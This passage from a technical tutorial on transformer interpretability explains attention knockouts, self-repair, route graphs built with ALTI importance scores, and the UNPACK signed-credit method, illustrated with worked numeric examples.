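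where $S'$ is the size after the intervention. Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. On average, across many layers, the normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda warn against treating this as a precise figure.

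Some of the remaining repair came from individual feed-forward neurons that had been cancelling the head's output and stopped when the head was removed. If a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. The neurons responsible varied between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher can't prevent the repair by switching off a fixed set of neurons.

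The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens, and removing a helpful head sometimes raised the score. An average over many prompts can therefore hide cases where the repair was complete or excessive.

Both studies replaced the outputs of layers or heads rather than blocking attention edges. A knockout also changes those outputs, so it can cause the same responses, though their size may differ. A layer window should prevent some of these responses. If attention layer 20 takes over from layer 18 by reading the same source, a window that covers both layers blocks both reads. The window can't prevent the rescaling or the change in the feed-forward blocks.

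To detect repair, the researcher can record how much each later component adds to the answer's score in the clean and blocked runs. If some contributions rise as those of the blocked heads fall, the change in the final score understates the blocked heads' role. Holding the normalisation factor at its clean value shows how much of the repair is due to rescaling. Rushing and Nanda also advise against replacing outputs with zeros, which disturbed the scale most, and suggest path patching as an alternative to replacing whole components.

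### General damage

A large effect can also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda note that interventions can produce internal states that models were not trained to handle, so the models can behave erratically.

Two participants in a 2023 training programme encountered this problem in a one-week project on GPT-2 small. They used nearly the same prompt as Ferrando and Voita, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". For each pair of tokens, they zeroed the post-softmax attention weight between the two tokens in every head and measured the change in the logit difference between the two names. They then drew a graph of the ten strongest connections.

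Based on earlier work on this task, the participants expected five connections, such as one from "Mary" to the last word, "to". Four of the five appeared in the graph, and the missing one had a weak effect in the right direction. The graph also had connections that made little sense for the task, including links from "When" and "Mary" to the first "and", and from that "and" to both occurrences of "John". The participants suspected that blocking these connections had damaged the model, because a token near the start has few others to attend to.

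One test substituted information instead of removing it. For one pair of tokens at a time, it replaced what the reading position took from the source with what that position would have taken from the prompt "When Felix and Sarah went to the store, Diego gave a book to". The suspect connections disappeared from the ten strongest, while most of the expected pattern remained. Substitution should do less damage than removal because the reading position still receives a normal vector in the usual place.

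However, the substitution is weaker evidence of damage than it appears. "When" is the first word of both prompts and can't attend to later words, so its state is the same in both. Its connection to "and" would therefore have disappeared under substitution even if the model needed it. The connections from "and" to "John" are a better test because "and" can attend to the name before it, which differs between the prompts. Their disappearance suggests that the name carried by "and" matters little, but the model might still need something else from that token, such as the fact that it joins two names. A connection that disappears under substitution may therefore have carried information that both prompts share, so its disappearance doesn't establish that the knockout result came from damage.

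The participants also tested a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on a longer prompt, a Python program of more than 500 tokens. The model had to choose the variable with the right type for a function call. Blocking single pairs gave strange connections from the first line break to tokens hundreds of positions later, while many connections in the relevant definitions were weak. Blocking whole lines at once showed a clear flow from those definitions to the function call, though the graph still contained a strong connection from an irrelevant function. Blocking larger groups can thus reveal information spread over many tokens, but it can also disrupt the model more.

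Control blocks in the same layers, discussed earlier, help to detect damage. For example, blocking random text in the experiment by Abhinandan and colleagues had small effects, so blocking just any text of that length probably doesn't harm the answer. The model's prediction after the block can also help. If the block stops "by" from attending to "Beats Music" but not to "is owned", an otherwise intact model should name some other company. If it predicts a comma or repeats a word, the block has probably disrupted more than the subject. A third test is to apply the same block to prompts whose answers shouldn't depend on the blocked tokens. Any large drop on those prompts suggests damage.

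### Routes outside attention

In hybrid models, recurrent layers such as the state-space layers described earlier can still carry information between tokens when attention is masked. Batra and colleagues measured how much this matters in their debate experiments.

They took cases in which a model's previous answer was X and the peers who disagreed all answered Y. The margin $m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$ is the model's preference for the peers' answer over its own. The complete knockout stopped every later position from reading the peers' messages, in every layer that has attention. As a baseline, the researchers replaced each message with neutral filler of the same length. The share of the messages' effect that the knockout removed is

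$$\text{share removed} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{blocked}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{filler}}}.$$

| Model | Layers | Share removed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 attention, 24 recurrent | 80% (75–84) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 attention | 132% (122–144) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 attention | 117% (111–123) |

A share of 100% means that blocking the messages has the same effect as replacing them with filler. Suppose the margin is 2 in the clean run and 0 with filler. If the block lowers it to 0.4, the share is 80%. If the block lowers it to −0.64, the share is 132%, and the model prefers its own answer more strongly than it does with filler, which contains no argument.

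Batra and colleagues interpret values above 100% as "all of the effect". That is reasonable if the question is whether any influence gets through, but the excess also shows that blocking a message and replacing it are different interventions. One possible cause is that later tokens, when they can't attend to the peers, attend more to the model's own earlier response, which supports X. In a control consistent with this explanation, blocking part of that response from the final token increased the peers' measured effect by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma. Filler might also be a poor baseline if it shifts the margin itself, and general damage could push the margin in either direction.

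Given this excess, the 20% of the influence that remained in Qwen may understate how much the recurrent layers carried. If the block also pushed Qwen's margin towards its own answer, as it may have done in the other two models, that push would hide some of the influence that got through. The figure also doesn't fully separate the contribution of the recurrent layers from that of the attention layers, because information that arrives through a recurrent layer can later pass between other tokens by attention.

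A patching experiment gives some independent support for a difference between the models. Batra and colleagues replaced the states of the words that described a peer's track record with those from a prompt that described a different record. At layer 12 of 32, this transferred 24% of the difference between the two prompts in Qwen but only 3% in Llama. Information was therefore still moving from those words to later tokens in Qwen at a depth where this transfer was almost complete in Llama. The experiment doesn't show that recurrent layers carried out the later transfer, and because the study included only one hybrid model, other differences between the models could be responsible.

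If the source token still affects the output when every attention edge out of it is blocked, either the mask has a mistake or the information is taking a route outside attention. The check described earlier for coding errors can detect this: with the edges blocked, the researcher swaps in another subject of the same length and sees whether the output changes. To test the recurrent route itself, the researcher has to intervene on what the source token feeds into the recurrent layers, as Sharma and colleagues did in Mamba. In a hybrid model, blocking attention alone, the recurrent input alone, and then both would show how far each route can replace the other.

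### What a null result and a large effect support

A knockout that has no effect shows only that the model can give the same answer without those edges when everything else is free to adjust. The edges may still carry relevant information in the normal run. To conclude that the model doesn't use them, a researcher would also need to block possible relay tokens and substitute routes, and show that later components didn't compensate.

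A null result is more convincing if the same block has an effect where one is expected. Abhinandan and colleagues found that blocking the question had no significant effect in one order but caused a 5.6-point drop in the other. They also tested the difference between the two orders directly and found it significant, which is better than comparing a significant result with a non-significant one. Precision matters too. The 95% interval for the 5.6-point drop runs from 2.0 to 9.6, so if the interval for the null result is about as wide, the experiment can't rule out a drop of around 3 points.

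A large knockout effect is evidence that the answer depends on something the block changed. If control blocks of similar size and attention weight have little effect, the dependence is probably specific to the blocked edges. To identify what information those edges carried, the researcher needs a substitution that changes only that information. Even then, the result doesn't show that the route is the only one, because losing one of several useful routes can also reduce accuracy.

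The size of a knockout's effect doesn't reliably show how much an edge contributes. Suppose two heads add 1 and 0.5 to the answer's score, and later components repair 70% of the loss of the first but none of the loss of the second. Removing each head separately lowers the score by 0.3 and 0.5, so the smaller contributor looks more important. If the first head had added 3, removing it would lower the score by 0.9 and it would rank first. Rushing and Nanda argue that the harm is limited in practice because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and repair is rarely complete. Knockouts are therefore more reliable for finding the main routes than for ranking routes of similar strength or deciding which weak ones to discard.

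## Building a route graph from one forward pass

Self-repair occurs in response to an intervention, so a method that doesn't intervene avoids it. Ferrando and Voita give this as one reason to build a route graph from an ordinary forward pass. Tracing the large contributions back from the prediction requires no second prompt and no guess about which positions matter. But because the graph describes only that pass, it can't show what the model would do without a given edge.

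### Nodes and edges

A node is the residual stream at one position at one point in the network. Each position has a node for its initial token vector and two per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block. An edge is a vector that the model adds to form the next node.

At each position, the state after attention has an incoming residual edge from the same position's state in the layer below, and attention edges from that position and every earlier one. The state after the whole layer has two incoming edges, one from the feed-forward block and a residual edge from the state after attention.

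Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, count 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges in the graph for a 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each. Because they count each head separately, more than 99% of the edges are attention edges. The count includes only the last position in the top layer, since nothing the other positions compute there can affect the prediction.

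### Splitting the output of attention

An attention block adds one vector to the stream, and the graph needs to know how much of it came from each source position. The formula for a head given earlier is already a sum over source positions. Written out for all $H$ heads, and with the layer normalisation that we left out before, the state after attention is

$$x_i^{\ell,A} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, x_j^{\ell-1} L_j W_V^{h} W_O^{h}.$$

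Each term in the double sum is the vector that one head carries from one source position. In a model with 12 heads per layer, "by" in the Beats prompt receives 60 of these vectors in every layer, plus the residual.

The split treats two quantities in the formula as constants, although both depend on the input. The first is the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}^h$, which the model computes from the states at both positions. Ferrando and Voita use its value from the recorded run. The second is the matrix $L_j$, which stands in for layer normalisation. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Every step except the division by $\sigma$ can be written as a fixed matrix plus a bias, so fixing $\sigma$ at its recorded value gives the whole operation that form.

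Keeping $\sigma$ fixed would give wrong results for a different input. For example, (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it normalises to (1, −1). The vector (6, 2) also normalises to (1, −1), but keeping $\sigma$ at 1 would give (2, −2). For the recorded run, the split is exact. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) had already shown that the output of a whole attention block, including the residual and normalisation, is exactly a sum of transformed input vectors.

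The biases add a constant vector that belongs to no source position, and Ferrando and Voita's formula omits it. A simple test of the code is to check that all the vectors plus the biases add up to the saved state.

### Scoring an edge

Suppose a node's state $y$ is the sum of incoming vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$. Ferrando and Voita score each vector by how close it is to the sum, and then divide by the total so that the scores at each node add up to one:

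$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\right), \qquad \mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}.$$

The L1 norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's components. For example, three incoming vectors, (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1), sum to (4, 1), which has norm 5.

| Incoming vector | Distance to (4, 1) | 5 minus distance | Proximity | Importance |
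|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| (1, 1) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| (0, −1) | 4 + 2 = 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The score can be worked out one component at a time. Where $y$ has a positive component, a vector's score rises by the amount it adds in that direction, up to the size of the component. The score falls by one for every unit by which the vector overshoots, and for every unit it adds in the opposite direction. The vector (0, −1) only opposes the sum, so its total score is negative and the formula sets it to zero.

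The score comes from ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), a method that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) developed in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* to explain the outputs of text classifiers. Earlier work had split attention in the same way but scored each vector by its Euclidean length. Ferrando et al. objected that length ignores direction, even though the vectors that attention delivers point in widely different directions, especially in the lower layers. They also objected that Euclidean length squares each component, so a few unusually large components can dominate it. If one component is 10 and ten others are 1, the large one makes up half of the L1 norm but 91% of the squared length.

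In tests on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, Ferrando and colleagues deleted the tokens that each attribution method ranked as most important, or kept only those, and measured the change in the predicted probability. ALTI beat the others in every combination of model and dataset. This supports using the score in route graphs only indirectly, because route graphs apply it to one edge at a time in models that generate text. The tests measured the importance of whole input tokens in classifiers, after ALTI had combined the scores from every layer.

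### Summing over heads

Scores for single heads are more detailed than needed to see which positions exchange information, so Ferrando and Voita add up the importances of all the heads that connect the same two positions. They include the residual edge in the sum for a position's attention to itself, because both start at the same node. The summed graph therefore doesn't show how much information reached "by" through the residual edge and how much through attention to itself.

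ALTI adds the vectors from all heads and scores the result, whereas Ferrando and Voita score each head's vector and add the scores. Scoring heads separately undervalues a source when parts of its heads' vectors cancel out. Suppose two heads carry (2, 2) and (2, −2) from "Music" to "by", and the residual is (2, 0). The sum of all three is (6, 0). Each head's vector is at distance 6 from this sum and scores zero, so the residual gets all the importance. If the two heads' vectors were added first, they would make (4, 0), which would have an importance of 0.67.

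### Searching backwards from the prediction

The search starts at the last position's final state, because that vector alone determines the prediction. At each node it keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then moves to the nodes where those edges begin. Adapted from Ferrando and Voita, the procedure is:

```
run the model once and save all states, attention weights and outputs
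graph   = {}
current = {final state at the last position}
while current is not empty:
    next = {}
    for each node y in current:
        for each vector z that enters y from a node x:
            if importance(z, y) > tau:
                add the edge x -> y to graph
                add x to next
    current = next
```

Each round moves down half a layer, so in a model with $L$ layers the search ends after at most $2L$ rounds. It can also start from any other position to trace the model's prediction there.

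To continue the example, suppose (4, 1) is the state at "by" in the second layer of a two-layer model. It is the sum of the residual (3, 1), (1, 1) from "Music" and (0, −1) from "Beats". For simplicity, the second feed-forward block adds nothing. The table lists the nonzero edges from this state down to the token vectors.

| State | Incoming edge | Vector | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "by" after attention, layer 2: (4, 1) | residual | (3, 1) | 0.67 |
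| | attention to "Music" | (1, 1) | 0.33 |
| | attention to "Beats" | (0, −1) | 0 |
| "by" after layer 1: (3, 1) | residual | (2, 1) | 0.75 |
| | feed-forward | (1, 0) | 0.25 |
| "by" after attention, layer 1: (2, 1) | residual | (1, 1) | 0.67 |
| | attention to "owned" | (1, 0) | 0.33 |
| "Music" after layer 1: (4, 3) | residual | (3, 2) | 0.71 |
| | feed-forward | (1, 1) | 0.29 |
| "Music" after attention, layer 1: (3, 2) | residual | (2, 2) | 0.80 |
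| | attention to "Beats" | (1, 0) | 0.20 |

The state at "Music" is (4, 3), but the head's matrices and attention weight change it, so only (1, 1) arrives at "by". At the next step down, the search scores what went into (4, 3), regardless of which part of it the head passed on.

The threshold decides which of these edges make up the graph.

| $\tau$ | Edges kept | Tokens that the graph reaches |
|---|---|---|
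| 0.40 | 3 | "by" |
| 0.30 | 7 | "by", "Music", "owned" |
| 0.15 | 10 | "by", "Music", "owned", "Beats" |

With $\tau$ at 0.15, "Beats" appears in the graph through "Music", which acts as a relay token, even though the direct edge from "Beats" to "by" has an importance of zero. With $\tau$ at 0.40, the graph contains no token from the company's name. The residual edges at "Music" score 0.71 and 0.80, but the search never reaches them because the edge from "Music" to "by" scores only 0.33. An edge below the threshold therefore also excludes any edges that the search could reach only through it.

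### Multiplying through the layers

A route graph uses each score only to decide whether an edge stays. Attention rollout, the path-multiplying method from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, instead gives every input token a share of the final state. It averages the attention weights over heads into one matrix $W$ per layer, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results through the layers:

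$$A^{\ell} = 0.5\,W^{\ell} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{L} A^{L-1} \cdots A^{1}.$$

Row $i$ of $R$ gives the share of each input token in position $i$.

Rollout improved on raw attention weights in its first test, a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. At the top layer, rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each token, compared with 0.29 for raw weights. Both did badly on a pretrained DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where the correlation with a gradient-based score was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights.

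Rollout assumes that attention and the residual always contribute equally, and it ignores the vectors that the weights multiply. The route graph's score avoids both weaknesses. If the attention weight from "by" to "Beats" were 0.8 in the second layer of the example, rollout would attribute at least 0.4 of the state at "by" to "Beats", even though the vector from "Beats" pointed away from the resulting state.

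*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* warns that rollout also favours early tokens in models where tokens can't attend to later ones. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over the tokens they can attend to, rollout over three layers attributes 45% of the last position to the first token, 25% to the second and 30% to itself. The first token's share is larger than the second's only because the second token also attends to the first at every layer.

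ALTI keeps the multiplication but replaces the attention weights with its own contribution scores. In the example, it would give "by" 0.44 from its own token, 0.27 from "Music", 0.22 from "owned" and 0.07 from "Beats". ALTI analyses only attention blocks, so these figures leave out the feed-forward edges. The graph at $\tau = 0.15$ includes "Beats" despite its small total, because every edge on the route from "Beats" to "by" passes the threshold. Over many layers, the total can be much smaller still. A route with twenty edges of importance 0.5 passes any of the usual thresholds, but the product is about one in a million. Route graphs are therefore better for finding the path of a transfer than for measuring how much of an input token reaches the end.

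### Choosing the threshold

Ferrando and Voita use a $\tau$ of 0.04 for their example graphs of GPT-2 small, 0.03 for counting how often its heads appear, and 0.01 for Llama 2. They give no rule for choosing $\tau$. Because the scores at a node sum to one, at most 24 edges per node can pass a $\tau$ of 0.04, and at most 99 can pass a $\tau$ of 0.01.

A given threshold $\tau$ is stricter when more vectors enter a node. At the 15th position in GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, 181 vectors enter each attention node. An equal share would be 0.0055, and a $\tau$ of 0.04 is about 7 times that. At the 100th position in a model with 32 heads per layer, 3,201 vectors enter, and a $\tau$ of 0.01 is 32 times an equal share, which makes it the stricter threshold even though it is lower. A fixed $\tau$ therefore tends to remove more attention edges from a long prompt than from a short one. Researchers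 who compare graphs should use prompts of similar length or check that the differences hold at several thresholds.

Kervadec and colleagues avoid the threshold by fixing the number of edges. Their search keeps a list of edges that lead into the graph built so far. It adds the highest-scoring edge to the graph, puts the edges that lead into that edge's source node on the list, and repeats until the graph has the chosen number of edges. With three edges, the example gives the same graph as a $\tau$ of 0.40. This makes graphs of equal size easy to compare, but it gives simple and complicated predictions the same number of edges. The search still cannot add a strong edge that feeds into a weak one until it has added the weak one.

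A more principled way to choose the threshold is to build graphs at several thresholds, run the model with only the edges in each graph, and keep the smallest graph whose output is close enough to the original. One measure of closeness is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the full model gives "Apple" 0.8 and "Gap" 0.2, and the graph gives 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.2. This check needs extra runs, so the method no longer takes a single forward pass.

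The size of graph that passes such a check depends heavily on the scoring. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, used a threshold on the plain L1 norm of each vector, without dividing by the total at each node. The error then fell roughly linearly as the graphs grew, with no natural cutoff. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, graphs with about 30% of all edges recovered little more than the most likely token. With normalised scores and a fixed budget, 0.1% of the edges were enough for the most likely token, and 1% recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability. The earlier paper concluded that computation in language models is generally dense, while the later one concluded that it is sparse.

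The inputs also differed in length, at about 20 words in the first paper and 40 in the second, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gap may arise because vectors tend to be longer in later layers, so a single threshold on their raw length removes too much from the early ones. Whatever the cause, the number of edges in a route graph depends as much on the scoring method as on the model.

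### Closeness or length

Both papers replaced Ferrando and Voita's score with the length of each vector. In the first example, the L1 norms of the three vectors are 4, 2 and 1, which gives shares of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The vector that opposes the sum now gets a nonzero share. This can help if the aim is to reproduce the output, since leaving it out would also change the sum.

Kervadec and colleagues report that length gave smaller errors than closeness at the same graph size, but they changed the closeness score for the comparison in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. They raised all values by the absolute value of the lowest one instead of setting negative values to zero. Suppose the residual has a value of 100, one attention vector has −1, and another 3,199 have values near zero. Ferrando and Voita's original formula gives the residual nearly all the importance. After the shift, the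 residual has 101 and the 3,199 others have about 1 each, so the residual's share falls to 3%. The comparison is therefore a poor test of the original score. However, Kervadec and colleagues say in *Sparse or Dense?* that the original score tracked output quality poorly, so the concern about closeness may still be justified.

### Feed-forward blocks, heads and prompts

Feed-forward blocks usually get higher scores than attention heads, as Ferrando and Voita point out, because the method divides attention into many small vectors and leaves each feed-forward output whole. A feed-forward vector is also compared only with the residual, so with a $\tau$ of 0.04 it stays in the graph if its share of their combined score exceeds 4%. Ferrando and Voita suggest separate thresholds for attention and feed-forward edges but do not test them.

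The same imbalance affects how to interpret a graph's mix of edges. In the graphs with 0.1% of edges, Kervadec and colleagues found about 50% attention edges, 20% feed-forward edges and 30% residual edges. They infer that the model needs only a tiny fraction of its attention edges. That may be true, but an attention vector has to stand out among thousands to get a high share, so the scoring would favour feed-forward and residual edges even if attention mattered a great deal.

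Pruning can come before or after summing over heads. Ferrando and Voita drop the single-head edges below $\tau$, rescale the rest to sum to one, and then add up the heads. They noticed no significant difference when they summed first. A difference should appear when many heads share a transfer, as heads did for the option names in Laya. For example, if twelve heads each carry a vector from "Music" with an importance of 0.02, one head carries a vector from "owned" with 0.06, and the residual has 0.70, then a $\tau$ between 0.02 and 0.06 removes "Music" when pruning comes first. Summing first keeps "Music", with a total importance of 0.24. The edge from "owned" survives in both cases.

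| Incoming edge | Pruned at 0.04, then summed | Summed, then pruned at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| residual | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| "Music" (12 heads) | removed | 0.24 |
| "owned" (1 head) | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Pruning before summing over heads suits a study of individual heads. Summing first is safer for studying which positions exchange information, because pruning first can remove a large transfer that is split across many heads.

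The last choice is how many prompts to use. A graph of one prompt shows the full route, token by token, but some of its edges may be specific to that prompt. To find heads that matter for a task, Ferrando and Voita build a graph for each of many prompts and count how many graphs contain at least one edge from each head. This count discards token positions and treats an edge just above the threshold the same as one ten times larger. A small change in $\tau$ can also change the count sharply. For example, a head whose largest edge always scores 0.028 appears in no graph at $\tau = 0.030$ and in every graph at $\tau = 0.025$. Averaging the importance avoids these threshold effects, as Ferrando and Voita do when comparing Llama 2's heads across domains such as code and arithmetic, with 1,000 sentences from each.

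### The LM Transparency Tool

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes software released by researchers at Meta that builds and displays these graphs. The user picks a model, enters a sentence and clicks on a token to see the routes behind the prediction at that position. The user can also adjust the threshold to make the graph denser or sparser and see which edges remain at a stricter setting.

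Clicking on an attention edge shows which heads are responsible for it. For a selected head, the tool displays its attention weights next to a map of its contributions. Each row of weights sums to one regardless of the head's importance, while the contributions sum to the head's importance at that step. A head that attends mostly to a sink can therefore have a bright attention map and a nearly empty contribution map. Clicking on a feed-forward block lists the neurons that contributed most.

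The tool can also project any state, or the output of any block, head or neuron, onto the vocabulary to show which tokens it promotes or suppresses. In one example from Tufanov and colleagues, a 125-million-parameter OPT model has to complete the end date of a war that began in 1732, and the feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32. The tool's main advantage over a bare graph is that the projection suggests what a component added, as well as the graph showing that it contributed.

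The tool comes with GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models. According to the documentation for Facebook Research's *LLM Transparency Tool*, users can add any model that the TransformerLens library supports by editing a configuration file, while other models require new code. Tufanov and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters and warn that models too large for one machine might not work. To study many prompts, users can call a Python function that returns the graph for a given threshold without the visual interface. The licence allows only non-commercial use.

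## Reading a route graph and correcting its score

Route graphs need no contrastive prompts, so Ferrando and Voita could apply them to ordinary text. Their main results concern Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers of 32 heads each. It is far behind current models, but the results show what importance scores can suggest about a model and which questions they don't settle.

### Findings in Llama 2-7B

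Ferrando and Voita ran the model on 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text, and recorded how much each head and feed-forward block contributed at every position. They labeled a head a previous-token head if the token just before the reading position supplied more than half of the head's influence in at least 70% of cases. Almost all of these heads were by far the most important in their layers.

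Other heads, in the lower layers, merge the pieces of a long word that the model has split. A subword-merging head takes most of its information from earlier pieces when it processes a later one. It contributes almost nothing at the first piece because there is nothing to merge yet. These heads were also among the most important in their layers.

At the first period in a text, heads and feed-forward blocks contributed almost nothing except in the first and last few layers, so the state passed nearly unchanged through most of the model. This happened even when the period didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". Ferrando and Voita suggest that the first period plays the same role for later tokens as the marker at the start of the text. Their evidence is the attention map of one head, in which the tokens after the period divide their attention between the period and the marker.

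Ferrando and Voita looked for specialised heads by comparing C4 with computer code, addition and subtraction problems, and sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on C4. Different heads were important for code, arithmetic and non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, and they found no head that was specific to only one of the non-English languages.

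They also examined the weights of a few specialised heads to see which tokens each head's value and output matrices can promote. One code head promoted "return" and its variants, and another promoted "iOS" and "Xcode". This evidence doesn't depend on the importance scores, but it shows what a head can write rather than how the model uses it.

| Claim about Llama 2-7B | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Previous-token and subword-merging heads matter across ordinary text | importance scores |
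| Some heads specialise in arithmetic | importance scores |
| Some heads specialise in code or non-English text | importance scores; weights of a few heads |
| The state at the first period hardly changes in most layers | importance scores |
| Later tokens treat the first period like the start marker | one attention map |

Ferrando and Voita tested none of these claims by intervention. The claims about important heads need such a test most, because a head can supply a large share of the next state without affecting the prediction much. The scores don't show whether Llama 2 would do worse at addition without its "addition heads". The claim that the state at the first period hardly changes needs testing least, because the score directly measures closeness to the next state.

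### What the score leaves out

An edge's importance doesn't depend on whether it helps the answer. Suppose the state at "by" after the last attention layer has only two components, which are the scores for "Apple" and "Gap". Four incoming vectors add up to (4, 3), so "Apple" scores one point higher than "Gap".

| Incoming edge | Vector | Importance | Effect on "Apple" minus "Gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
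| residual | (1, 2) | 0.33 | −1 |
| attention to "Music" | (3, 0) | 0.33 | +3 |
| attention to "Beats" | (0, 3) | 0.33 | −3 |
| attention to "owned" | (0, −2) | 0 | +2 |

The edges from "Music" and "Beats" have the same importance, although one supports the right answer and the other opposes it. The vector from "owned" opposes the sum, so the graph leaves it out at every threshold. But without that vector, the state would be (4, 5) and the model would answer "Gap".

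Cancellation on this scale may be common in real models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) splits predictions into signed contributions. In one of its examples, where a model predicts "likely" in a sentence about a second Brexit referendum, 94% of the contributions cancel out. The paper argues against using absolute values, or keeping only the positive contributions, when adding up influence along paths. It also argues against computing the maximum flow through the edges, because this measures how much a path could carry rather than how much arrives.

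The score also leaves out why a head attends where it does, because it takes the attention weights from the recorded run as given. For example, a head at the last word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" might give "Mary" an attention score of 3 and "John" a score of 0, which makes the weights 0.95 and 0.05. If an earlier component supplied those 3 points by changing the query, the weights would be equal without it and the head would copy both names. The route graph scores the edge from "Mary" by what it delivers, but gives the earlier component no credit for directing attention there. That component can appear in the graph only if its own vector makes up enough of the state at "to".

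### UNPACK: signed credit through keys, queries and values

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, propose UNPACK, a method that addresses all of these omissions and needs only one forward pass. It builds on their observation that heads and feed-forward blocks have the same form, in which a set of scores selects from a set of values. The scores select source positions in a head and neurons in a feed-forward block, where each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream.

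UNPACK traces credit backwards from the answer:

1. Measure how much the output of each component at the last position raises or lowers the answer's score. This is the component's credit, and it can be negative.
2. Divide a head's credit among its source positions. The variant that worked best does this by how far each weighted value points along the attention layer's output, so a value that points against the output gets a negative share.
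3. Divide the credit at each source position into three equal parts, one each for the key, the query and the value. Split each part among the earlier components that contributed to it.
4. Divide a feed-forward block's credit among its neurons, and then among the components that activated them.
5. Repeat until all the credit has reached the token vectors, then add it up at each position.

The equal division among keys, queries and values is a convention. Nothing in the run shows that each deserves a third.

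Signed shares also become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9, dividing by their sum gives shares of 10 and −9, so one unit of credit turns into ten units and minus nine. Repeated over many layers, this would swamp everything else. Chen and colleagues therefore divide by a number that cannot fall too low. For contributions $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the share is

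$$\mathrm{share}_i = \frac{r_i}{D}, \qquad D = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)\,\max\Big(\Big|\sum_j r_j\Big|,\ 0.8\sum_j |r_j|\Big).$$

In the example, $D$ is 15.2 and the shares are 0.66 and −0.59. They add up to only 0.07, so most of the credit disappears. The floor takes effect whenever the smaller side accounts for more than a tenth of the total size, so UNPACK loses credit in the cases where signs matter most. The ranking needs a floor, but its exact value didn't matter between 0.2 and 2. With any floor in that range, the right name outranked both mentions of the wrong name on all ten test prompts. With no floor, it outranked the first mention in 70% of prompts and the second in 50%.

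### How well UNPACK works

Chen and colleagues tested six variants in GPT-2 small on 100 sentences of the "Mary and John" type. They measured how often the correct name received more credit than any other token.

| Credit passes through | Right name ranked first | Ranked first, ignoring the start marker |
|---|---|---|
| keys only (three variants) | 1–21% | 38–58% |
| keys, queries and values (three variants) | 51–97% | 98–99% |

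Most of the gain comes from tracing queries and values as well as keys. The best variant reaches 97%, compared with 51% and 64% for the two variants most similar to it, mainly because it gives little credit to the start marker, a typical attention sink. At the heads that copy the name, the start marker's value had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the attention output, while the right name's value had 0.93.

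Chen and colleagues chose this variant on GPT-2, then applied it unchanged to five Pythia models. It ranked the right name first on 76% of prompts in the 160-million-parameter model and on every prompt in the other four, which range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues don't report the same measure for route graphs, so we can't tell from these figures how much UNPACK improves on them.

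Ranking the right name first is also an easy test, because the model only has to copy the answer from the prompt. Chen and colleagues ran a harder one, tracing the score of the wrong name, "John", relative to "Mary". GPT-2 uses the second "John" to detect that the name repeats, and then suppresses it. The first "John" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the second "John"'s place received 23.9% when they traced its own score and 8.7% when they traced another name's. Repetition reduced the credit at that position to roughly the level of an unrelated name. The first mention also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models. These results are better evidence for signed credit than the 97%, because an unsigned score would not distinguish copying from suppression.

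A trace can also start from a head instead of the answer. Earlier work had found that the heads that copy the right name rely on other heads to steer their queries away from the repeated name. When Chen and colleagues counted only credit through queries, one of these steering heads typically ranked first among the earlier heads. When they counted credit through all three inputs, its median rank was fourth. They point out that feed-forward blocks and early heads accumulate credit just because many paths pass through them. Restricting the trace to one input reveals the known connections, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar task won't know which input to choose.

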